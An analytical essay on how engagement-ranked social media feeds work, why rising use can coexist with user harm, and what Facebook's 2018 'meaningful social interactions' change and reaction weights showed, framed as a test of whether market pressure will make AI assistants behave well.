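# Engagement-Optimized Social Media Feeds as a Precedent for AI Assistants

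## How engagement ranking works and the argument drawn from it

Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and other social media platforms hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look through, so each company uses software called a recommender system to pick a small number for each user and put them in order. The ordered list is the user's feed. Engagement is the recorded use of these items, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Most platforms order the feed by engagement ranking, in which the company predicts how much engagement each item will get from the user and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top.

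Amazon was recommending products in the late 1990s, but the large social platforms adopted recommendation algorithms only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their audiences and revenue then grew, while critics blamed the feeds for political division, false information and harm to teenagers' mental health. Some people who work on AI safety now cite this history as a precedent. AI companies also sell to very large numbers of users, and some have trained chatbots on those users' reactions. Whether the precedent holds depends largely on how ranking works.

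### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides feed ranking into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. It then gathers candidates with a quick, rough method, because the pool can contain billions of items; Narayanan puts the number of candidates at a few hundred. Next, a more careful model scores each candidate for the particular user, and the platform orders the candidates by score. Finally, the platform adjusts that order for other purposes, such as keeping one prolific account from filling the screen.

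To score a candidate post, a machine-learning model first estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking, replying or sharing. It relies mostly on records of past behavior, so if people with a similar history replied to similar posts, the estimate for a reply goes up. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves data on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions for any one person are poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 in 100.

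Companies rank by engagement partly because they have nothing better to measure. They care about revenue and about users coming back, but they have no good way to trace either to a single post shown at a single moment. However, they can see immediately whether a user clicked on or replied to each post.

To turn the predictions into an order, the company multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much it values that action, and adds up the results:

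score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The general formula is score = Σ wₐ × P(a), where the sum is over every possible action a, wₐ is the action's weight, and P(a) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post.

Suppose a user could see either of two posts, a neighbor's photograph of her tomatoes or an accusation that the town council has wasted money. The model makes these (invented) predictions:

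| Action | Tomato photograph | Council accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Share | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 2 for a reply and 3 for a share, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.25 and the accusation scores 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.19, so the photograph ranks first. If the weight of a reply rises from 2 to 10 and nothing else changes, the photograph scores 0.33 and the accusation scores 0.51, so the accusation ranks first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 4. Quarrels about the council gain readers because they draw replies, even though the company decided only that replies should count for more.

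Twitter, now X, revealed real ranking weights when it published part of its code in 2023. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered for 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. If a share counts as a retweet, those ratios would give the council accusation about three times the score of the tomato photograph. Weights can also lower a post's rank. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet." In the invented example, if 1 in 100 viewers would tap that button under the accusation and the tap weighed −20, the accusation's score would fall by 0.20, putting it back below the photograph.

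The method has stayed the same through several generations of prediction models. X released new code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The predictions now come from a model based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, but the final score in xAI's *X algorithm* is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement. Other platforms apply the weights earlier. Their engineers assign a value to each kind of recorded action and then train a neural network to predict that value directly, so the company still chooses which actions count and how much.

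### How A/B tests decide which ranking ships

The company doesn't know how well a new set of weights will work until it runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Suppose 500,000 users keep the reply weight of 2 and another 500,000 get the weight of 10. After two weeks, the first group averages 30.0 minutes a day and the second 30.2. If daily use varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 25 minutes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05 minutes, so a difference of 0.2 minutes is four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The company then gives everyone the new weight, unless another metric it tracks has dropped.

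Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new weight caused the extra minutes. The test leaves out effects that its metric doesn't measure or that appear after it ends. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and they list TikTok's two key metrics as time spent and retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Two weeks of data on minutes can't show whether the same people sleep worse half a year later. The comparison also misses changes that affect both groups. If writers notice that accusations now spread further and write more of them, users with the old weight will read those accusations too, and the comparison will understate the new weight's effect.

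Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdout experiments, in which some users keep the old version for 12 months or longer, and to publish the aggregate results. A long holdout would reveal harms that build slowly in individual users, if someone measured them. It would be less effective at revealing harms that spread from one group to the other.

### How attention becomes revenue

Minutes matter so much because the large social platforms charge most users nothing and sell advertising. Revenue is roughly the number of users multiplied by the minutes each one spends, the ads shown per minute, and the price of an ad. If a platform has 100 million daily users who each spend 30 minutes a day and see one ad a minute, and each ad brings in half a cent, it earns $15 million a day. The extra 0.2 minutes from the new reply weight would add $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, if ad prices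 held steady. Moehring and colleagues note that longer use also produces more data for targeting ads, and better-targeted ads make later minutes of use worth more.

Under this arrangement, advertisers are the paying customers. A user who regrets an evening on the platform has already seen the ads and has no subscription to cancel, so the regret costs the company money only if it drives the user away. In a later interview with Sentinel, Ivan Vendrov, a former AI researcher at Google and Anthropic, discussed subscriptions as a possible source of better incentives.

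### Do customers punish products that misbehave?

Some people argue that developers have a strong commercial reason to make AI systems behave well, with or without regulation, because customers will drop a product that deceives them, ignores their instructions or ruins their work. Skeptics answer that social media companies faced the same customers and competition, and made money from use that harmed people.

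The criticism of social media predates the current chatbots. At a Senate hearing in April 2021, researchers testified that algorithms built to earn revenue by keeping users engaged threatened individual thought and democracy (Roll Call, *Social media algorithms threaten democracy, experts tell senators*, 2021). Facebook, Google and Twitter took the opposing side.

Two years later, the AI researcher Stuart Russell presented a more specific version of the argument to the Senate. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he argued that a recommender system trained to maximize clicks learns to change users over time so that their choices become easier to predict, rather than learning to supply content that suits them. He reasoned that people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so even an algorithm with no political slant should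 increase polarization. He based this on theory and simulations, and added that company secrecy kept researchers from testing it at scale. A Berkeley team that included Russell, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan has studied the same mechanism. CITRIS, a University of California research center, summarized the team's finding as evidence that certain recommender systems influence users' preferences, beliefs and moods.

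The ranking formula gives some reason to doubt Russell's version. It scores each post on the user's next reaction, and no term in it rewards a change in the user's tastes a month from now. To produce the long campaign Russell describes, a company would have to train its system on whole sequences of visits, or repeatedly use A/B tests to choose versions that happened to change people in profitable ways. A simulation can show that either could happen, but not that either did. Such a campaign also seems hard for a system to carry out when users don't click on most of its recommendations.

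In a simpler mechanism, posts that provoke a reaction rank higher, and creators notice and make more of them. Narayanan thinks most of the troubling effects come from people and algorithms acting on each other, and gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. He also points out that predictions can be accurate across millions of people even when they are weak for individuals, and this mechanism only needs the first kind of accuracy.

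In an earlier essay, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon complained that platforms optimize for clicks, time spent and daily users, which are only weakly related to what people care about. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on the big platforms and assumed that a better-designed system would make that time 1 percent better. On those figures, the loss comes to a million years of healthy life every year, though they said they had little trust in such numbers.

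They were optimistic about the market, however. They argued that no company had built a better recommender, even though one would make money, because the research is difficult and competitors share the benefits, so each firm waits. They expected heavy investment once somebody showed that such systems were practical and profitable, and on this model the improvement is "inevitable." They gave roughly a 30 percent chance that the model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine their analysis. X still ranks by predicted engagement in 2026, which counts somewhat against their prediction but does not refute it, because they set no date.

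Vendrov and Nixon's essay originally listed addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalization among the effects of these systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the evidence for this was thin, and in October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note agreeing that it was "quite weak and speculative." Shah had similar doubts about Tristan Harris, the former Google designer at the center of the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. When an interviewer said that WhatsApp has bad outcomes even without a ranked feed, Harris cited lynchings linked to WhatsApp, as though they supported his case against feeds. Shah wrote only that he expected the film itself to dwell on problems and not weigh harms against benefits. He thought nobody had shown whether recommender systems are harmful, and that data of even middling quality should count for more than a plausible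 story.

Much of the disagreement is about whether harm shows up in the metrics companies track. Some faults do show up. For example, Twitter penalized posts that users would reject, and platforms vary the sources in a feed because monotony drives people away in the long run. The market argument works well for these faults, but it is much weaker when a harmed user keeps scrolling or when the harm falls on someone who never opened the app.

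### Four claims inside the precedent

"Social media shows that the market will not make AI safe" bundles together four claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Optimizing for engagement caused harm.
2. The market rewarded it.
3. The companies knew.
4. Correction came late and from outside.

To test whether engagement ranking causes harm, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change how their feed is ranked, for instance by showing posts in order of time. Deactivation experiments, which pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay, measure the effect of the whole platform, including messages from friends. A chronological feed is also an imperfect comparison because it favors whoever posts most often.

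A company's growth alone does not show that the market rewarded harm. The company may have grown because people like seeing photographs of their relatives, and it might have grown just as fast with a less harmful ranking. An internal test in which people used the more harmful version more would be much better evidence, as would managers rejecting a safer version because use fell.

The companies published some of what they knew. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that content draws more engagement the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, and that people engage with it "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." He called this a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues dispute that, because ranking by engagement encourages creators to produce such content in the first place. Zuckerberg therefore knew that engagement can differ from stated preference, meaning what users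 say they want when asked. Other documents would be needed to prove that the companies also knew a feed makes people ill or makes them hate their political opponents.

Platforms have clearly come under outside pressure. Legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and more than a dozen became law, though opponents then challenged many of those in court. The European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023. But a change made under pressure is not necessarily a correction. Shah made this point about the changes that Harris counted as vindication, observing that a company may alter its product in response to public outcry whether or not the problem was serious or the change helps. A change counts as a correction only if the harm fell afterwards, and if a company made it early and on its own initiative,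 it supports the market's side of the argument.

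## Why use and revenue can rise while users lose

People usually choose more of what they like, so a company whose customers use its product more has some reason to think the product has improved. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they do. A social media company makes this inference when it concludes from extra minutes in an A/B test that users prefer the new ranking. But people often keep scrolling after they would have preferred to stop, which is the simplest reason to doubt that conclusion.

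### A model of scrolling too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it either way.

Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self weighs a visit to the platform against other ways of spending the time. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

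- v̄ is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is the value of the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items in total.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness."

Once the reflective self has had enough, the user sees at least one more item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. These probabilities add up to p/(1 − p), the average number of wasted items. Each one costs the user W and brings nothing. The averages for a whole visit are therefore:

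items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

surplus = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.8, so the user wants five items. Each is worth 3 and takes time worth 1, so the five give a surplus of 10. Every wasted item then subtracts 1.

| p | Wasted items | Items seen in a visit | User's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

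When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the user sees more than twice as many items and loses most of the net benefit, but still has no reason to quit. At 0.95, she would do better to stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she foresees this and never opens the app, so the company would record no use instead of 24 items. Use peaks when p is 10/11, where she sees 15 items and her net benefit is zero. A company that kept raising p would see use grow steadily up to that point, and then its users would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit.

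The company in this model wants to make users happy, but it can observe only how many items they see, not what they gain. Subscriptions would remove the incentive to show more ads, but a subscription company that judged its feed by use could still mistake use for benefit.

More use can also be good for the user. If q rises to 0.9 while p stays at zero, she sees ten items and gains 20. She would also see ten items if q stayed at 0.8 and p rose to 0.83, but she would gain only 5. The company can't tell from the length of her visits whether q or p rose.

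Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues include a version of their model in which v̄ rises along with p. If v̄ equals 3 + p and the other numbers stay the same, the surplus climbs from 10 to about 11.5 as use goes from 5 items to 6.2. It then falls, reaching zero at about 20 items. Optimizing for engagement therefore helps this user only up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

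### How much use comes from poor self-control

The model doesn't show how moreish real feeds are. The best evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. One intervention paid people for a limited period to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that these apps are habit forming. The other let people limit their own future screen time. These limits substantially reduced use, although someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need them.

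They fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. Brookings, the think tank that published the team's 2026 policy brief on the experiment, gives the figure as about one-third. The estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also covers the apps as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking.

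It also doesn't show that the average user loses overall, because people can have a self-control problem with something that is good for them on balance. If 31 percent of the items in the earlier example were wasted, the user would see about 7.2 items and still have a net gain of 7.8.

The experiment also casts doubt on a reassuring part of Kleinberg's theory, which is that a user predicts her own behavior correctly and so stays away once a visit would leave her worse off. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.95 will open the app expecting to gain 9 and will lose 9 instead. If she keeps making this mistake, the company's metrics will look excellent because they will show 24 items a visit.

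### Users who would rather the platform didn't exist

Even people with perfect self-control can use a platform that makes them worse off. Suppose all of a student's friends organize their social lives on Instagram. In this example, with invented figures, using Instagram leaves her $4 worse off than she would be if it didn't exist, and staying off it while her friends use it leaves her $14 worse off. She would have to be paid $10 to quit alone, but would pay up to $4 for everyone to quit. An economist who asked only about quitting alone would conclude that Instagram benefits her by $10.

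In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used choices with real incentives to test whether TikTok and Instagram leave the college students who use them worse off. Both platforms benefited the students on the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given. When the researchers also counted the harm a platform does to people who aren't on it, the net benefit was negative. The students wanted payment to quit on their own, but would have paid to have everyone quit, themselves included.

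College students may be unusually exposed to this kind of pressure, so the result may not hold for a 50-year-old who follows gardening accounts. It is also about whether the platforms exist, not how they order their feeds, and a chronological Instagram could trap students in the same way. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating use, or even the price people put on their own access, as proof that a product is good for them.

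Other harms affect people who don't use the platform, such as a shopkeeper falsely accused in a popular post. He has no account to close, so even a long retention test won't record the customers he loses.

Weak competition can make this worse. In the Kleinberg model, W is the value per item of whatever else the user could do with her time, including using a rival platform. With the numbers above, a company can get her to see at most 15/W items before she stays away. That limit is 15 items if W is 1, but it falls to 10 if a better rival raises W to 1.5. A company with no good rivals can therefore waste more of its users' time before they leave.

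A competing platform doesn't necessarily help users. If it also maximizes engagement, its own users get almost no surplus, so nobody has much reason to switch. TikTok and Instagram compete for the same students' attention, and Bursztyn and colleagues found the trap on both. A rival that wasted less of its users' time would also have to persuade whole groups of friends to move at once. Market concentration probably adds to the problem, but these results suggest that splitting up a large platform would not be enough to solve it. They also suggest why a company might refuse to change its feed unless its rivals had to do the same.

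### Why a longer test can give the opposite answer

The strongest reason for optimism is that users who lose out may leave over several months. If they do, a company that measures for that long will find that treating them better increases its revenue.

Google found this with the ads on its search page. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether bad ads teach people to ignore ads. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer didn't work well, because small variations in the immediate effect of an ad change could hide slower shifts in users' habits. Instead, they typically showed two groups different ads for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in click rates had to come from what people had learned during those months.

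They also found a way to track the learning as it happened. One group always saw the new version, and each day they also showed it to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old one. Both groups were then seeing the new version and differed only in their past experience.

People who had seen worse ads became less willing to click on later ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this to the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this long-term effect, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business.

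The Google study comes from the company's search ads group and reports the direction of the business effect but not its size. Search is also an unusually favorable case, because someone who wants a plumber and lands on a useless page knows at once that the ad wasted her time. Someone who has spent an hour on a feed may not know which post she should have skipped. Facebook's ads may not produce a comparable reaction. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a study by researchers at Meta and three universities, draws on a long-running experiment in which a random group of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. A deactivation experiment found no significant differences between this group and users who did see ads.

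Notifications are a milder example from social media. Instagram used to decide which notifications to send by predicting clicks, but some people who click would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022), which owns Instagram and Facebook, describes a newer model that estimates how much difference each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. This shows that a company can annoy its users less without losing engagement, but not that it would accept a loss of engagement to do so.

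The most direct evidence on feeds comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Most of those platforms combine predicted engagement with quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for instance by marking down clickbait.

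Facebook tested the value of these scores by removing several from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The early effect also reversed at YouTube when it lowered the rank of videos it classified as "trashy." Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

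Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for only one or two weeks. Based on Facebook's numbers, the results of a test that short would have favored dropping the company's defenses against clickbait. Some platforms also run holdout experiments for 6 to 12 months, which is much better. But Facebook's results reversed somewhere between one month and two years in, so even a six-month test might have ended too early to show the reversal.

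Removing engagement ranking, however, seems to reduce retention. Several platforms told the workshop that users they kept on roughly chronological feeds for months or years spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to return. Those on Twitter saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. If returning is a good sign that users benefit, these experiments are evidence that engagement ranking serves them better than a chronological feed does. But the ranked feeds also included quality scores, and the experiments measured effects only on readers.

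### Which harms show up in retention

Falling retention will lead a company to correct a harm if the harm falls on users, they notice it, and they have somewhere better to go. The company must also wait long enough to see them leave, and give their departure more weight than the minutes of use it gained in the meantime. Clickbait meets the first two conditions because it misleads readers and they soon notice. A student whose friends are all on Instagram may understand the harm but have nowhere better to go. Someone who underestimates how much she uses an app may never connect her bad evenings with it.

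Whether a company launches a change also depends on whether it tracks total use or the number of people who return. Suppose that, in the example where p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, half the users are busier, so their time is worth 1.2 per item instead of 1. The busier half would now lose 1.8 on a visit, so they stop coming. The others go from 6 items to 14. Averaged over everyone, use rises from 6 items to 7, while surplus falls from 8.4 to 0.5. A company that tracks total use will launch the change, even though a count of returning users would show that half have left.

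Even optimizing for retention can reward the wrong behavior. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now trains its recommender system on behavior that predicts whether people will come back. After adjusting for how many items a user had seen, they found that shallow browsing was a misleading sign that the user would return, and that saving items and exploring related ones in depth were better signs. In A/B tests, rewarding these better signs increased engagement and retention.

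The new target improves on counting clicks, but it still favors longer visits, partly because people came back sooner after them. They typically returned about 2.2 hours sooner after visits longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. A strong habit could produce this correlation as easily as a satisfying visit could. In the Kleinberg example, the user who wastes time on nine of 14 items also keeps coming back.

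Companies could ask users directly what they want. Researchers have tested a feed on X ranked by stated preference, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items to predict what people would say they wanted. These predictions are weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

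Broader survey questions about well-being or polarization are even harder to use. Ranking changes typically move the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations by the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 39,000 survey answers in each group. An effect that small could matter across a billion users, but a team choosing between two versions of a feed would rarely detect it.

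Users could also try to correct the feed by refusing to engage with things they'll regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the Kleinberg model to study when this works. A user has to give up something tempting now to get better recommendations later, so only people who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, and the rest end up serving its goal. In Shirali's model, even a small button that takes some effort to press makes steering much easier, because it lets users signal their dislike without leaving.

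People rarely use real buttons of this kind. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users touch the ranking controls, and Facebook found that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Even so, when Facebook used those few negative reactions to predict what other people would dislike and ranked posts accordingly, survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

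## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed

In 2017, Facebook users liked, commented on and reshared posts less than before. They had also been writing fewer posts for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed the decline. Staff never worked out why, though they came to suspect that professionally made video contributed. They feared that users who no longer interacted would eventually stop visiting. In January 2018, the company responded by changing how it ranked posts in its main feed, the News Feed.

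Outsiders know the details mainly because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) drew on them for their Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Mark Zuckerberg had publicly presented the change as a sacrifice. He said research showed that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. The documents show that Facebook was also responding to a decline in engagement. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and then made the market argument for good behavior: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

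### How the new points worked

Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Each interaction on a post earned points, and the company ordered the feed to produce as many points as possible. Staff had little more than a month to choose the values, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much feedback leads people to post more. They settled on these values for the first half of 2018:

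| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (30 in the Journal's account) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word fragments. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying the points by 0.5 if they were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

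The multipliers favored friends, but a comment was worth so much more than a like that a post could still score higher with interactions only from strangers. In a hypothetical example using Facebook's values, a photograph of a puppy gets 60 likes and 4 significant comments, all from friends whose interactions count in full, and earns 60 + 120 = 180 points. A post about immigration gets 10 likes and 30 significant comments, all from strangers, and earns (10 + 900) × 0.3 = 273 points. A five-word insult also earned as many points as a kind message of the same length.

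The survey was unlikely to reveal this problem. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told CNN that the document doesn't mention asking people about the posts themselves or the comments they might leave. Staff also overrode some of the answers. Many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as a conversation between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but staff still gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words attached.

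### What happened to use

The change helped Facebook's business. In the company's August 2018 tests, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Company researchers wrote in a November 2019 note that it had also raised revenue during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz reports that users spent more time looking at their News Feeds. The two news reports rely on different internal notes, which may have measured different things.

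The gains didn't last everywhere. By April 2018, Facebook had found that the new ranking was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. So within about six months of the change, the company had evidence that engagement and users' stated preferences were moving in opposite directions.

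### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or accept poor results.

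Peretti had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and other publishers had lost much more. But Facebook's staff checked part of his complaint against their own data. In a November 2018 memo, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this at their readers' expense. The correlation doesn't prove that the negative comments caused the clicks, because a story about race or abortion might attract both. But ranking by comments will favor such stories either way. Nieman Lab (2021) described an outside report from 2019 that found the change had pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns.

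Political parties had similar complaints, and in April 2019 Facebook researchers wrote that several in Europe believed the change had made politics worse. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

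Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. However, parties rarely admit to becoming more negative, and parties in different countries gave the same explanation. Outside data add little evidence. Constella Intelligence, a risk protection firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics and society rose 43 percent over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, which would have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

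### The fixes Facebook made and refused

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained unusually high amounts of false, toxic and violent material. In April 2019, one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

Staff later focused on a part of the ranking called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it spread through reshares. A user might therefore see a post because her friends' friends were likely to argue about it, whether or not it interested her. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

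Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. In her April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that "[w]e wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is good evidence that management would give up a safer ranking to protect engagement. Zuckerberg was also judging the proposal by MSI, the company's stand-in for valuable interaction, even though the question was whether MSI had been rewarding the wrong things.

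In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. By then, the company had faced heavy criticism over how people used the platform before the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said Facebook had decided that relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics did more harm than good.

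Some of Facebook's existing defenses were weaker than its staff believed. When its systems classified a post as bad, they could cut the post's ranking score in half. An ordinary post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they could lose half their score and still appear at the top. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported this in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. They also found that Facebook had given live videos up to 600 times the weight of other posts to encourage people to use the feature, and that this helped several low-quality videos go viral.

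### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions in 2016, one of them an angry face, and from 2017 it counted each as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger response. An employee warned that favoring controversial posts could bring in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes." Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry face to show dislike, although this would make Facebook show them similar posts more often.

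In 2018, the company cut the value of each emoji reaction to four likes. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on false, toxic and low-quality posts about politics and health. In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to count several types of reaction as one like or as nothing. At the last minute, the company dropped the plan to do this worldwide. An employee later explained that the company chose caution because the plan would have treated some emotions differently from others.

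In 2020, further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes and then, in September, cut the angry face to zero while raising "love" and "sad" to 2. Staff had debated whether to set the angry face at 0 or 0.5, and Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable."

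After Facebook set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one of the documents, their activity didn't change. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were or how long Facebook tracked activity, and short tests can mislead. But if the result is right, Facebook had been spreading more of this material without increasing how much people used the site.

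The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. Facebook had given the "love" reaction the same extra weight, and people used it about 25 times as often, so "love" promoted far more posts. The objection is fair for the feed as a whole, and nobody has shown that Facebook set out to promote anger. But the extra weight for "angry" did move posts that drew that reaction above those that drew only likes, and removing it reduced misinformation.

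The episode is evidence against a simple form of the precedent, in which a company has to harm its users to make money, because Facebook seems to have earned nothing from the harm. It is also evidence against expecting a company to fix whatever it can fix for free, since more than a year passed between the 2019 proposal and the final cut.

### What the documents can't establish

The documents are good evidence that the 2018 ranking favored divisive posts and gave publishers and parties a reason to write more of them. They are much weaker evidence that the change harmed society. The findings journalists reported mostly concern clicks, comments, complaints and the spread of false posts. An increase in negative posts doesn't show whether voters came to hate each other more or believed the false things they read. The documents are also a selective sample, because Haugen and then reporters chose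 what to release, and many of the people who wrote them worked on teams whose job was to look for problems.

Facebook relied on this gap in its reply. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said spokesman Andy Stone, noting that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change" because Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

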